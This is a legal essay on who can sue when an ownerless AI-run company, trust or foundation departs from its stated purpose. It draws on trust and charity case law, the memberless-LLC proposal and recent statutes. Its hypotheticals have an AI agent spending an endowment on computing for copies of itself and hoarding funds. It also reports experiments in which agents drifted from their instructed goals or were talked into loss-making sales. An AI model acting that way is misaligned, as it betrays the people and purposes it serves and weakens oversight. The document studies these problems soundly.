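# Who can sue when an ownerless AI-run entity departs from its stated purpose

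## Why a purpose needs someone who can enforce it

An AI-run entity is a company, trust or foundation in which an AI agent, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks with little human direction, makes the daily decisions. It is ownerless if no shareholder, member or beneficiary has a claim to its assets. An ownerless entity still has a stated purpose, which is set out in its founding document and which the law obliges its managers to pursue. Human managers have run trusts and charities under this kind of duty for centuries, and some have spent the money on other things. The law that grew out of the resulting disputes is the best guide to what would happen if an AI agent did the same.

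Suppose a donor puts $5 million into a foundation set up to give tenants free legal advice, and an AI agent controls its bank account. For two years the agent pays lawyers to advise tenants. Then it stops funding the advice and buys computing power instead, reasoning that a larger system will one day help more tenants. This is drift, conduct that moves away from the stated purpose, whether or not it is yet a legal breach. By now the donor is dead, the foundation has no shareholders, and most of the tenants who would have received advice have never heard of it. Even if the new spending is plainly a breach, a court will not consider it unless someone with a right to sue brings a case.

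### Standing, and who usually has it

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. In the United States, it can involve two requirements. First, the law that governs the entity, whether trust, charity or company law, must give the claimant a right to sue over the conduct in question. Second, in federal courts only, the claimant must show a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and that a judgment would remedy. The Supreme Court derives this second requirement from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies".

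A claimant can meet the requirement of trust law and still fail the constitutional one. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), two retired members of a pension plan sued over its alleged mismanagement under a federal statute that let plan members bring such claims. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing, because their pensions were fixed and they would receive the same monthly payment whether they won or lost. A person who sues only to defend a purpose, and gains nothing by winning, would have a similar difficulty in federal court. Article III does not bind state courts, which hear most disputes over trusts and charities. In those courts, the main question is whom trust, charity or company law allows to sue.

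Shareholders in an ordinary company have money at stake and keep watch on the managers. They can vote directors out or sell their shares. Their right to sue is more limited. Heape (2008) points out in *Non Charitable Purpose Trusts in the Channel Islands* that company law long treated the company itself as the "proper plaintiff", which leaves shareholders little room to sue directors on their own account.

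In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can enforce the trustee's duties. A trust begins when one person, the settlor, supplies property for another, the trustee, to hold and manage under legal duties. Usually the trustee must manage it for the benefit of particular people, the beneficiaries. Smith (2018), in *Give the People What They Want?*, lists their rights: to be informed, to demand an account of what the trustee has done with the property, to enforce the trust, and to sue for breach.

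An ownerless entity has creditors, and creditors also watch managers, but they are little help when the entity drifts from its purpose. A supplier can sue over an unpaid debt but has no grievance while its bills are paid. In the tenants' example, the seller of computing power is the only party that benefits from the change.

### The beneficiary principle

A purpose trust exists to carry out a purpose, not to benefit named people. People may gain from it, as pupils gain from a trust for education, but they do not have a beneficiary's rights. English judges decided early on that they would not recognise a trust that nobody could enforce. Lawyers call this the beneficiary principle.

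The usual starting point is *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804). In Binnington's account in *From Bishops to Blessings*, the Bishop of Durham introduced himself to the grieving sister of the collector Clayton Cracherode a day or two after Cracherode died, and offered to help with her affairs. She made him her sole executor, and her new will left him most of her estate, about £30,000, to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he thought best. He insisted on taking it as a trustee and not for himself. When she died, her cousins sued.

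Sir William Grant, who heard the case first, held that "benevolence and liberality" covered more than charity, and that the trust failed. He reasoned that a power over property that no court can control is ownership, and the bishop was not supposed to be the owner. He therefore wrote the sentence that later courts repeat, "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." On appeal in 1805 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, agreed, reasoning that a court must be able to review how a trustee runs a trust, and to carry out the trust itself if the trustee dies. The money went to the next of kin.

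*Morice* is a less clear authority for requiring an enforcer than its fame suggests. Much of the problem was the wording, because no judge could have told whether the bishop had misspent money on "liberality". Morris (2020), in *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*, gives uncertainty as the reason the gift failed. That leaves open what should happen when a purpose is clear but nobody can sue to enforce it.

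The settlement in *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) held shares in The Observer Limited, the newspaper company, for purposes that included "the preservation of the independence and integrity of newspapers" and better understanding between nations. Although these aims were worthy, Mr Justice Roxburgh struck the trusts down because the purposes were uncertain and, separately, because nobody had standing to enforce them. George Bernard Shaw's estate met the same obstacle a few years later, when a court held that his trust to develop a new English alphabet was not charitable and therefore failed.

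The Court of Appeal confirmed the rule in *Re Endacott, decd.; Corpe v Endacott* (decided 1959, reported 1960), a case with a willing trustee. Albert Endacott left the residue of his estate to the parish council of North Tawton in Devon "for the purpose of providing some useful memorial to myself". The council wanted to keep the gift and brought the appeal. It argued first that the words only explained his motive, so the money belonged to the council outright. Failing that, it argued that the trust was valid because it served the public, or because a parish council could act only for charitable ends. Counsel for the attorney general also supported the gift, arguing that it was a trust for the local inhabitants and therefore charitable.

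Lord Evershed, who gave the leading judgment, rejected all of this. The words imposed a real obligation to provide a useful memorial, and many useful memorials are not charitable. Upholding the gift would have taken the court well beyond the decided cases. The residue therefore passed as if Endacott had made no will for it. The council's good faith made no difference, because nobody could compel it to carry out the trust. Viscount Simonds had made the same point a few months earlier, saying that "a purpose or object cannot sue" when he gave the opinion of the Privy Council, a London court of appeal for Commonwealth territories, in *Leahy v Attorney-General of New South Wales* (1959).

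These cases rest on the idea that a trustee owes a duty only if someone holds the matching right. If nobody holds it, nobody can make the trustee perform, so there is no real duty, and since a trust consists of duties, there is no trust. Smith now thinks this account is incomplete. For him, the deeper objection to purpose trusts concerns ownership. A person who gives property away normally puts it beyond the reach of creditors but loses the power to decide what happens to it. The settlor of a purpose trust gets the protection from creditors and keeps that power, while nobody else receives the benefit. The result is, in Smith's phrase, "a fund of property that is unowned". On that view, finding someone who can sue would not fix everything that is wrong with a purpose trust, but it would still fix the problem of departure from the stated purpose.

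English courts have made a few exceptions. They have upheld gifts for the care of particular animals and for graves and monuments, though Lord Justice Harman in *Endacott* called such cases "troublesome, anomalous and aberrant". Another exception is *Re Denley's Trust Deed*, reported in 1969. In 1936 a Cheltenham company, HH Martyn, had put land in trust as a sports ground, mainly for its employees. The employees owned no share of the land, but Mr Justice Goff upheld the trust because they were identifiable people who benefited from the purpose and could go to court to have it carried out. In Morris's view, the decision was wrong because only people with a beneficial interest, or the court itself, should be able to enforce a trust. English courts have nonetheless continued to rely on it. If the tenants in the opening example were a known group, such as the residents of one estate, *Denley*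 would be their best argument in an English court, but it would be little help to tenants in general.

Under the beneficiary principle, a trust that nobody can enforce fails, and the property goes back to the settlor or the family. Company law has no equivalent safeguard. Registration creates a company, and the company exists even if nobody can enforce its purpose clause.

### The attorney general and the appointed enforcer

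Charitable trusts have always been an exception to the rule. A charitable trust is a purpose trust, but it is valid because the attorney general, the government's chief law officer, can enforce it as the representative of the public's interest in charitable property. MacRae, in *The Attorney General's Role in Relation to Charities*, traces this role to the Crown's position as *parens patriae*, "parent of the country", which made the monarch protector of charity as well as of wards. The attorney general represents the objects of the charity in court. MacRae notes that no one else can speak for charity in general because it is not a legal person, although a particular charity named as a trust's beneficiary can sue for itself.

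Charitable gifts can also be valid when their terms are too vague for any other trust, because a court can settle the details. Whether a purpose counts as charitable therefore matters a great deal, and the boundary is technical. Education and the relief of poverty qualify, but Smith gives the care of a city's lost cats as an example of a purpose that does not. An ownerless entity has a public enforcer from the start if its purpose is charitable, and otherwise has to find its own.

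Jersey in 1996 and the Cayman Islands in 1997 passed statutes that permit non-charitable purpose trusts with an appointed enforcer, who watches the trustee and sues if necessary. Several American states followed with similar laws. *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, gives the power to enforce the trust to a person appointed by its terms or, if the terms appoint nobody, by the court.

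The trust lawyer David Hayton has defended this arrangement in principle, arguing that someone must be able to enforce a trust but that the enforcer need not be a beneficiary. The trust scholar Paul Matthews replies that the tie between the trustee's duty and the beneficiary's right defines a trust, and that without it the arrangement is closer to a contract. For anyone worried about an entity drifting from its purpose, whether the arrangement counts as a trust or a contract matters less than whether the enforcer will act.

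### What an enforcer needs

An enforcer, in the broad sense, is anyone with standing to hold an entity to its stated purpose. To be effective, an enforcer also needs information, a reason to act, and independence from the people or systems being monitored. The law gives beneficiaries of an ordinary trust standing and access to information. They have a reason to act because the money is theirs, and they are independent of a trustee who misspends it because their interests conflict. When there is no beneficiary, someone must deliberately provide all four.

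Standing is the easiest to provide, since a statute can confer it in one sentence. A right to information takes more drafting. The draft Guernsey law on purpose trusts that Heape examined let the enforcer ask the trustee for accounts, subject to the terms of the trust. Judges had worked out over generations what a beneficiary may see, but their decisions did not extend to the enforcer, a role newly created by statute. The Cayman statute addresses this by giving the enforcer the same rights to information as a beneficiary, unless the terms of appointment limit them.

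A reason to act is harder to create by law. Smith imagines a settlor who names "Jane" as enforcer. Jane gains nothing by suing and no one can make her do it, so the old problem has only moved from the trustee to Jane. This slightly overstates the problem, because the Guernsey draft put a legal duty on the enforcer and let several people, including the settlor, ask the court to intervene. A beneficiary can also choose not to sue, but she would be giving up her own money, so she has a reason to act that Jane lacks.

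A financial stake can even give someone a reason to want the purpose neglected. In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), a testator left £50 a year for the upkeep of his favourite black mare, and the court upheld the gift because the person who would inherit whatever was left over could go to court if the money was misused. But as the scholar L. McKay later observed, that person would gain most if nobody spent anything on the mare.

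Even an independent enforcer may need someone to watch them. Morris warns that an enforcer might conspire with the trustee to steal the property, and that to guard against this the settlor would need a second enforcer to watch the first, and so on without end. Kelvin Low, another critic, asks why a settlor who has found someone more reliable than the trustee does not make that person the trustee. The statutes that Heape surveyed relied mainly on the trustee to act against a failing enforcer, which Heape compares to expecting a company to dismiss its auditor for being too lenient. Heape would have enforcers rotate after a fixed term, as auditors do in many countries, so that they don't grow close to trustees. Charities face a similar problem. MacRae writes that if an attorney general agrees to change a trust in a way that harms charity in general, only that attorney general or a successor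 could challenge the decision.

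## How an AI-run entity can exist without an owner

No AI yet has legal personhood, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, so an AI agent cannot own a bank account or sign a lease in its own name. To control property, an agent needs an entity that the law already recognises and a document that makes the agent's decisions count as the entity's own. Founders can get both from ordinary company and trust law. The routes differ mainly in which humans remain after the entity is set up, and in whether any of them could go to court if it departs from its purpose.

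### A company whose only member leaves

The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed the best-known method in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It uses a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, write most of the internal rules themselves in a contract called the operating agreement. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern sets out four steps:

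1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company the hardware that the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members.

The company can still own land, make contracts and sue, but no human has a say in its internal decisions. The software can be as simple as an online broker of cloud computing, one of Bayern's examples. Such a company could keep a lawyer on retainer, with power only to respond to lawsuits, so that it would not lose cases by failing to appear.

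If the company departed from its purpose, the founder could no longer complain as a member, and there would be nobody else inside it to do so. Bayern stresses that the state can still regulate or dissolve the company and that others can sue it. But the company's internal structure would not help a person whose only complaint is that it has abandoned its purpose. A founder could protect the wording of a purpose clause, because the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute for the states, lets an operating agreement require an outsider's consent to any amendment. That requirement would not by itself let the outsider sue if the software failed to follow the clause.

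Bayern describes two variants for founders who doubt that a court would accept a company with no members. In the first, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Corporate statutes prevent companies from voting with such cross-holdings, but the typical LLC statute has no such rule.

The second variant keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines an operating agreement that names 1,000 strangers as members and requires 990 of them to agree to any new decision. For a small fee, 20 of them promise in advance to vote no. The members own the company on paper, and some might have standing to sue, but they have as little reason to do so as Smith's "Jane", the enforcer who gains nothing by suing.

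### Whether a court would accept it

Matthew Scherer has argued that Bayern misreads the statutes. By Bayern's account, the argument rests largely on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Scherer also notes that the statute refers to a manager as "him or her", and takes this as a sign that legislators expected humans to be in control.

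Bayern replies that a definition cannot override the working rules of the same statute. New York's dissolution rule allows an LLC to survive without members in some situations. Despite the statute's pronouns, New York companies have managed other companies for decades.

How long a company can go without members is less clear. Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default that the operating agreement can change, because it is not on the act's list of dissolution rules that founders cannot alter. Virginia's statute lets founders create an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) also considers an LLC without managers more likely to be lawful than a partnership without partners. After dissolution, the company would continue to exist through a winding-up period, which can last for years,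 and Bayern thinks software could control it during that time too.

Bayern's reading of the statutory text is more persuasive than the opposing one, but the legislators' intent supports him less. The provisions for memberless LLCs let lawyers keep ready-made companies "on the shelf" until a client needs one, and Bayern concedes that a shelf company differs from one that runs itself. A judge who disliked the result could rely on that difference. But Bayern needs only one state to agree with him, because courts elsewhere normally apply the law of the state of formation to a company's internal affairs.

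Scherer's broader objection is that courts would reject the whole arrangement as absurd. Bayern responds with the example of a robot-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and go to court. Bayern asks whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money, what standing the neighbours would have, and who has wronged them. This is a good defence of the company's existence, but it is discouraging for anyone who cares about its purpose, because tenants who hoped for legal advice from an AI-run LLC would face the same questions about standing and who had wronged them.

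Other critics, most prominently LoPucki in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accept that the method works and want legislators to stop it. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) summarises their argument that such entities would help people evade responsibility and conduct illegal business, and would weaken democratic control. These concerns are mostly about harm to outsiders. An entity departing from its purpose is a separate problem, since it could obey every law that protects outsiders and still spend nothing on that purpose.

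### Trusts and foundation companies

Bayern mentions trust law as another possible source of legal powers for software. A trust needs a trustee who can hold property, which an AI agent cannot do. The settlor would therefore appoint a person or company as trustee and require it, in the trust's terms, to follow the agent's decisions. If the purpose is not charitable, the settlor would also choose a jurisdiction that allows purpose trusts and name an enforcer. The trustee and enforcer would remain after the settlor died or withdrew, and the enforcer could sue the trustee.

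A purpose trust is much safer than a memberless LLC, at least on paper, because the trustee is a legal person with duties of its own and might refuse an instruction that plainly departs from the purpose. A settlor could try to remove this check by appointing a memberless LLC as trustee, which would leave the enforcer as the only human with a formal role. Regulators in places that license professional trustees would have a chance to object.

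A Cayman Islands foundation company combines features of a company and a trust. It is a legal person, so it owns property directly and needs no trustee. A founder registers it with a constitution that states its objects. Under the Foundation Companies Act of 2017, it can continue after its last member has left if its constitution allows this and it keeps at least one supervisor. A supervisor may attend and vote at general meetings without being a member. The company also has directors, who could agree to act on an AI agent's decisions. If the company departs from its objects, the supervisor is the obvious person to complain. The constitution can give rights to other people as well, but if the founder appoints a friend as the only supervisor and gives nobody else any rights, enforcing the purpose depends on that friend.

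### Entities for decentralised autonomous organisations

Some legislatures have written rules for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO keeps its rules and money in software on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and its participants usually vote with digital tokens. Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as LLCs since 2021, and the Marshall Islands passed a DAO statute in 2022. A Vermont statute lets an LLC use blockchain technology for all or part of its governance. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, describes such changes as accommodating businesses that operate entirely through code.

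*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the Wyoming and Marshall Islands statutes recognise the organisation and not any autonomous system inside it. Organisers register the DAO, and it still has members. It is not ownerless if they have a claim to its assets, and they can complain as members of a company. To make a Wyoming DAO ownerless, its organisers would still have to remove the members, which raises the same doubts as Bayern's fourth step.

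Many DAOs use older legal forms instead. *DAO Legal Forms Around the World*, a survey by Nina Reiser (summarised by the University of St. Gallen, 2026), lists the Cayman foundation company, the Guernsey purpose trust and the Swiss association as common choices, although none fits a DAO completely. In a foundation company or a purpose trust, token holders may vote on how to spend the money but have no legal right against the entity that holds it. Whether they can sue depends on the company's constitution or the trust deed, which they may never have read.

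### Proposals that keep a human owner

Several recent proposals would let AI agents run companies but would require a human owner. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which humans own and AI agents run. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which its owner would give to an AI manager. The law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The manager could give other agents narrower permissions.

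The main aim is to identify who is responsible for harm. AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, so a victim may not know whom to sue. The certificate would link an agent's action to a company with assets, and through it to a person. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues add that founders would have to disclose the real owners and that a public record would show every change of ownership.

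Arbel and colleagues contrast this with a bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress on May 29, 2026, for "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The bill would require such a company to declare its automation in its charter, include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and pay for the harm its agents cause. But it provides for no ownership disclosure, registry or digital keys, and they call it "a label, not a leash". Delaware's 2026 draft law would also set rules for AI-managed companies.

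Brensing proposes an operating company, run from day to day by an AI system, and a holding company, controlled by a natural person, that owns and directs it. The holding company bears ultimate liability and can veto the operating company's decisions or shut it down. Of all these designs, Brensing's pays the most attention to purpose. The operating company's articles would commit half of its net profits to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance and the possible recognition of artificial entities. The company would keep the other half to maintain and expand itself. Auditors would check every year whether it had kept to its purposes, and systematic, unjustified departure from them would trigger immediate suspension.

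An owner solves only part of the problem, because an owner has reason to protect money, not necessarily the stated purpose. If an A-corp promised free advice to tenants and its agent found a more profitable use for the funds, the owner might welcome the change. In Brensing's structure, the person who controls the holding company could stop the AI from drifting but could also cause the drift. Brensing relies on published reports, damage to reputation and possible legal costs to restrain the owner. The plan gives outsiders formal channels to report concerns, but it does not name an outsider with standing to enforce the purpose.

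These proposals would not cover some agents. Pearson observes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that the A-corp depends on an identifiable human owner, but an agent can lose any link to one. Its creator may die, disappear or deliberately release it, or a shell company with no assets may own it in name only. A legal requirement to have an owner works for founders who register, but the agents that most need an enforcer may belong to people who never register.

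### State laws against AI personhood

Four US states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026, when its bill became Public Chapter 781, according to FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. In June, High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on technology in schools as one of the state's only AI regulations.

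These laws target the AI system itself. Idaho's statute, which *Idaho Legislation* reproduces, says that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". It preserves the status of companies and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. The prohibition does not mention companies, so one formed later should not need this exception. Tennessee's law excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in its state code. The bill as introduced, which LegiPlex reproduces, kept corporations, firms, companies and associations within the definition.

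None of this blocks Bayern's method, which he designed for software that is not a legal person. The LLC is the legal person, and the software only supplies the decisions that the operating agreement makes binding. Trusts and foundations also still work, because a trustee or a company holds the property. A ban on AI personhood does stop an AI agent from becoming a trustee, and probably from becoming a member of an LLC where the statute requires members to be "persons". In states with such a ban, a founder who wants an AI-run entity has to have the agent act through a company or a human.

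An Ohio bill would go further and deny AI systems legal rights as managers and property owners as well as personhood, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. The property rule would change little, since the company would own everything even if the AI system could own property. The rule on managers could matter more if courts applied it to an operating agreement that leaves every decision to software. It would be much harder to enforce against a human trustee or director who always agreed with an AI agent.

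### What is known to exist

Public claims about AI-run companies often confuse a job title with legal control. When the sponsors of Tennessee's bill presented it, the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) said that companies, including a major international one, had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. Such an appointment is not evidence of an ownerless entity, because somebody had to make it and the company's owners keep their shares. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware's corporation statute requires directors to be natural persons.

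There is better evidence that AI agents do real business. Arbel and colleagues mention agents that trade financial instruments, plan live events and run a café. These examples show that software can take over the daily work, but not that anyone has given up ownership. Reiser's survey reports that DAOs hold assets through foundation companies and purpose trusts, but an AI agent does not control a DAO whose token holders vote on its decisions. Brensing's own project, which uses a Cyprus company, was still "under development" when the paper appeared, and it keeps a human in control.

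The ownerless cases that legal writers discuss are mostly hypothetical. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes "Orphan AI", a company's patent-analysis tool that sets up its own business. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a system that earns enough to pay for its servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. Agents without a responsible owner are less hypothetical. Pearson writes that thousands of people have already set loose bots built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. But such a bot is not an ownerless entity, because it has no legal existence, cannot own assets and has no founding document to depart from.

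Outsiders would struggle to recognise a real memberless LLC under an AI agent's control, because on the public register it could look the same as any other small company. An LLC's operating agreement is usually private, and under the uniform act the public certificate contains little beyond the company's name, address and registered agent. Bayern adds that a founder could give a false name for a member. Brensing counts the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 federal statute that requires companies to report their real owners, among the measures that partly address this. In March 2025, however, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the requirement.

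## When a departure from the stated purpose is a legal breach

An enforcer who has standing and knows that an AI agent runs the entity must still prove a breach. A departure from the stated purpose is not enough by itself, because managers may change how they pursue a purpose, or even pursue it badly, without breaching a duty. A court asks whether they had the power to act as they did, were loyal to the purpose, and took proper care. If so, it leaves the decision to them, even if the judge would have chosen differently.

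### The tests a court applies

An entity's powers come from its founding document and the statute that governs it. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche* (1875), a company formed to make railway carriages had agreed to finance a railway in Belgium. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the contract was void and that even unanimous shareholder consent could not make it valid. Modern statutes protect outsiders who make such contracts, and most company charters now permit any lawful business. Whether an act falls within the stated purpose matters more for trusts and charities, whose documents are usually narrower.

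A manager can also misuse a power while staying within its wording. Lawyers call this "fraud on a power", although it need not involve dishonesty. The Privy Council explained in *Vatcher v Paull* (1915) that it is enough to use a power for a purpose that the document that created it does not justify. For example, a power to buy computers for an archive does not cover buying them for another project.

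In a charity or purpose trust, managers owe their loyalty to the purpose. The most familiar breach is self-dealing, such as a trustee buying trust property for itself. A court will usually undo such a sale without asking whether the price was fair. Managers can also abandon a purpose without gaining anything themselves. The nonprofit corporation behind the Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles leased out the hospital and planned to spend some of the rent on medical clinics for the poor. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeal court held that the corporation existed to run a hospital and could not stop doing so in order to fund clinics, however worthy.

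Trustees owe a stricter duty of care than company directors. A trustee must show the care, skill and caution of a prudent person, while in many states directors are liable only for gross negligence. Directors can still breach the more lenient standard. In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School* (1974), the board of a Washington hospital had left large sums in bank accounts that paid little or no interest, some at banks with ties to board members. The judge applied the company standard and found a breach because the directors had failed to supervise the hospital's finances.

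Most challenges to a manager's decision fail because the law gives managers wide discretion. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves and honestly believed they were serving the company. Trustees get similar deference, although the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most US states have adopted, requires good faith even from a trustee with "absolute" discretion. An enforcer who sues only because they think an archive should have scanned its oldest records first will probably lose.

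This deference assumes that somebody exercised judgment. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), a settlor had appointed family members as trustees, and they signed whatever he put in front of them without reading it or knowing that they had a choice. An English judge held that their decisions were void because the trustees had never considered them. A trustee who approves everything an AI agent proposes is in much the same position. The Uniform Trust Code lets trustees delegate, but they must choose the delegate carefully, set terms that fit the trust's purpose and review the results. A court would probably expect at least as much of a trustee who relies on software. A memberless LLC may have no human whose honesty or care a court could examine, so the court would have to judge the LLC's conduct by its results.

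### How a purpose changes lawfully

Managers who want to do something the purpose does not allow can try to change the purpose. In a company, whoever has the power to amend the purpose clause can rewrite it, but the money the company already has may still be bound by the old purpose. Hahnemann Hospital in Boston broadened the purposes in its articles before a planned sale. In 1986 Massachusetts' highest court held that the hospital could amend its articles, but that gifts made before the amendment still had to be used for the earlier purposes. The court observed that people who give to a home for abandoned animals do not expect a later board to take up vivisection.

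The terms of a trust may also reserve a power to amend. If nobody holds such a power, the trustee has to go to court. The court can approve a deviation from an instruction about how to pursue the purpose if the purpose still makes sense but the instruction has become an obstacle. Albert Barnes required his foundation to keep his paintings exactly as he had hung them in a gallery outside Philadelphia. In 2004 a Pennsylvania judge allowed the foundation, which was short of money, to move the paintings into the city while keeping its purpose of art education.

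Under cy-près, a court can replace a failed charitable purpose with a close alternative. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money to turn public opinion against slavery, but the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery while his will was still in dispute. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the Massachusetts court redirected the money to educating freed slaves.

A trustee cannot obtain cy-près merely by showing that the money would do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left oil shares to help the needy and support other charitable causes in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. The shares rose in value from about $10 million to more than $250 million, and the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. A California judge refused in 1986 because the foundation could still spend the money in Marin. An AI agent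 that asked to redirect an endowment to a more effective use would be making the same argument. The Uniform Trust Code now allows cy-près when a purpose has become "wasteful", which makes the argument slightly stronger, but a court still decides whether to grant it.

Cy-près traditionally applied only to charities, but some purpose trust statutes extend a version of it to non-charitable purposes. Under the Guernsey draft that Heape examined, the enforcer could apply to the court when a purpose had been fulfilled or could no longer be carried out effectively.

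Vague purposes seldom need any of these procedures, because almost any conduct fits them. A vague non-charitable purpose usually fails at the start, as in *Morice*, although Heape notes that the Cayman statute provides a way to resolve the uncertainty. A vague charitable purpose survives, but a breach of it is hard to prove. OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity has this weakness. A very precise purpose can become impossible after a small change in the world. A purpose is easiest to enforce when it specifies the result but leaves the means open.

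### A hypothetical river archive

In a hypothetical example, a donor gives $10 million to a new American nonprofit corporation as a permanent endowment to "keep a free public archive of river-level records". The records come from gauges that a government agency maintains. Running the archive costs $300,000 a year. Two human directors have agreed to approve whatever an AI agent decides.

In case (a), the agent spends $2 million on computing power for itself. Buying computers is within the corporation's powers, since an archive needs servers. But this archive needs only about $50,000 worth a year, and the agent uses the rest to run more copies of itself on unrelated work. That misuse of the power is enough for a breach. The rule against self-dealing does not quite apply, because the agent is not a legal person and the corporation owns whatever the agent buys. Arguing that a more capable agent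 might one day run a better archive would not help the directors, because the logs would show what the computers were doing. The directors would also have failed in their duty of care if they approved the purchase without asking what it was for.

Case (b) is harder. The agent cuts spending to $30,000 a year, takes most of the records offline and saves the rest of the income, citing "preservation". Saving is within the corporation's powers, and nobody profits. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lists preservation of the fund among the factors a charity must weigh when deciding how much of an endowment to spend. Some states presume that spending more than 7 percent in a year is imprudent, but the act sets no minimum. Federal tax law does penalise many private foundations that spend too little.

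A court would probably accept a year or two of heavy saving if the directors could point to a plan, such as replacing the servers. It would be much less likely to accept five years of it while the archive was mostly closed. The act also requires the charity to consider its purposes, and the donor gave the money to keep an archive open, not to make the fund larger. After five years, case (b) is a breach, but the breach can't be traced to a single decision.

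In case (c), the agency closes the gauges and the agent switches to river levels measured by satellite. This is the most visible change of the three, but it is lawful because satellite measurements are still river-level records, so the choice of source is within the managers' discretion. They would have to check the accuracy of the new data, mark where the method changed and keep the old records available. If the donor had specified "records from the gauges", the corporation would need a court to approve a deviation. If the money had been for running the gauges, the corporation would need a court to apply cy-près.

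### Purpose, instructions and training

Human managers can read a purpose clause and know that it binds them. An AI agent's conduct depends on its instructions and the behaviour it learned in training, either of which may conflict with the clause. For example, if the archive's purpose is free public access but its agent's instructions are to keep the archive solvent, the agent could follow those instructions perfectly and start charging for access.

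Anthropic's experiments with an AI shopkeeper illustrate the gap between instructions and training. A version of its Claude model, named Claudius, ran a shop selling snacks and other goods in the company's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, were to "generate profits". Instead, employees talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes many of the problems to the models' training to be helpful, which made them behave like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

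In court, only the legal purpose counts. The directors could not defend a breach by showing that the agent had obeyed its instructions, and the agent's good intentions, if it had any, would not amend the clause. But the instructions and the model can both change without a vote or a public filing. If a company supplies the agent over the internet, it can update or retire the model, and the archive may start behaving differently overnight although its founding document is the same. The update itself is not a breach, but what the agent does next could be, and so could the directors' failure to test the new version before relying on it.

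### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers use "goal drift" to mean an agent's departure from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four AI models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and arranged the stocks so that no choice served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models received news and emails that favoured the other goal, but no order to switch.

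The drift score measured how far the share of the budget invested in the right stocks fell when the agent was under pressure. An agent that invested 80 percent correctly without pressure and 60 percent with it would score 0.2, and complete drift would score 1. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to pursue profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one greatly reduced drift. The most effective emails appealed to the models' training, for example by suggesting that more profit would help pension funds. Similarly, someone who wanted the river archive's money might have more success asking for it on behalf of flood victims.

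In a second experiment, Arike and colleagues had agents pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch back to the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. The agents were worse at selling the stocks they should no longer have held than at buying the right new ones. Such a failure to act is closer to the hoarding in case (b) than to the purchase in case (a), and it is harder to prove as a breach.

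*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters when newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the same test. In another experiment, a newer model took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and received the record of its decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Replacing an agent that has drifted may therefore not stop the drift if the replacement works from its predecessor's files.

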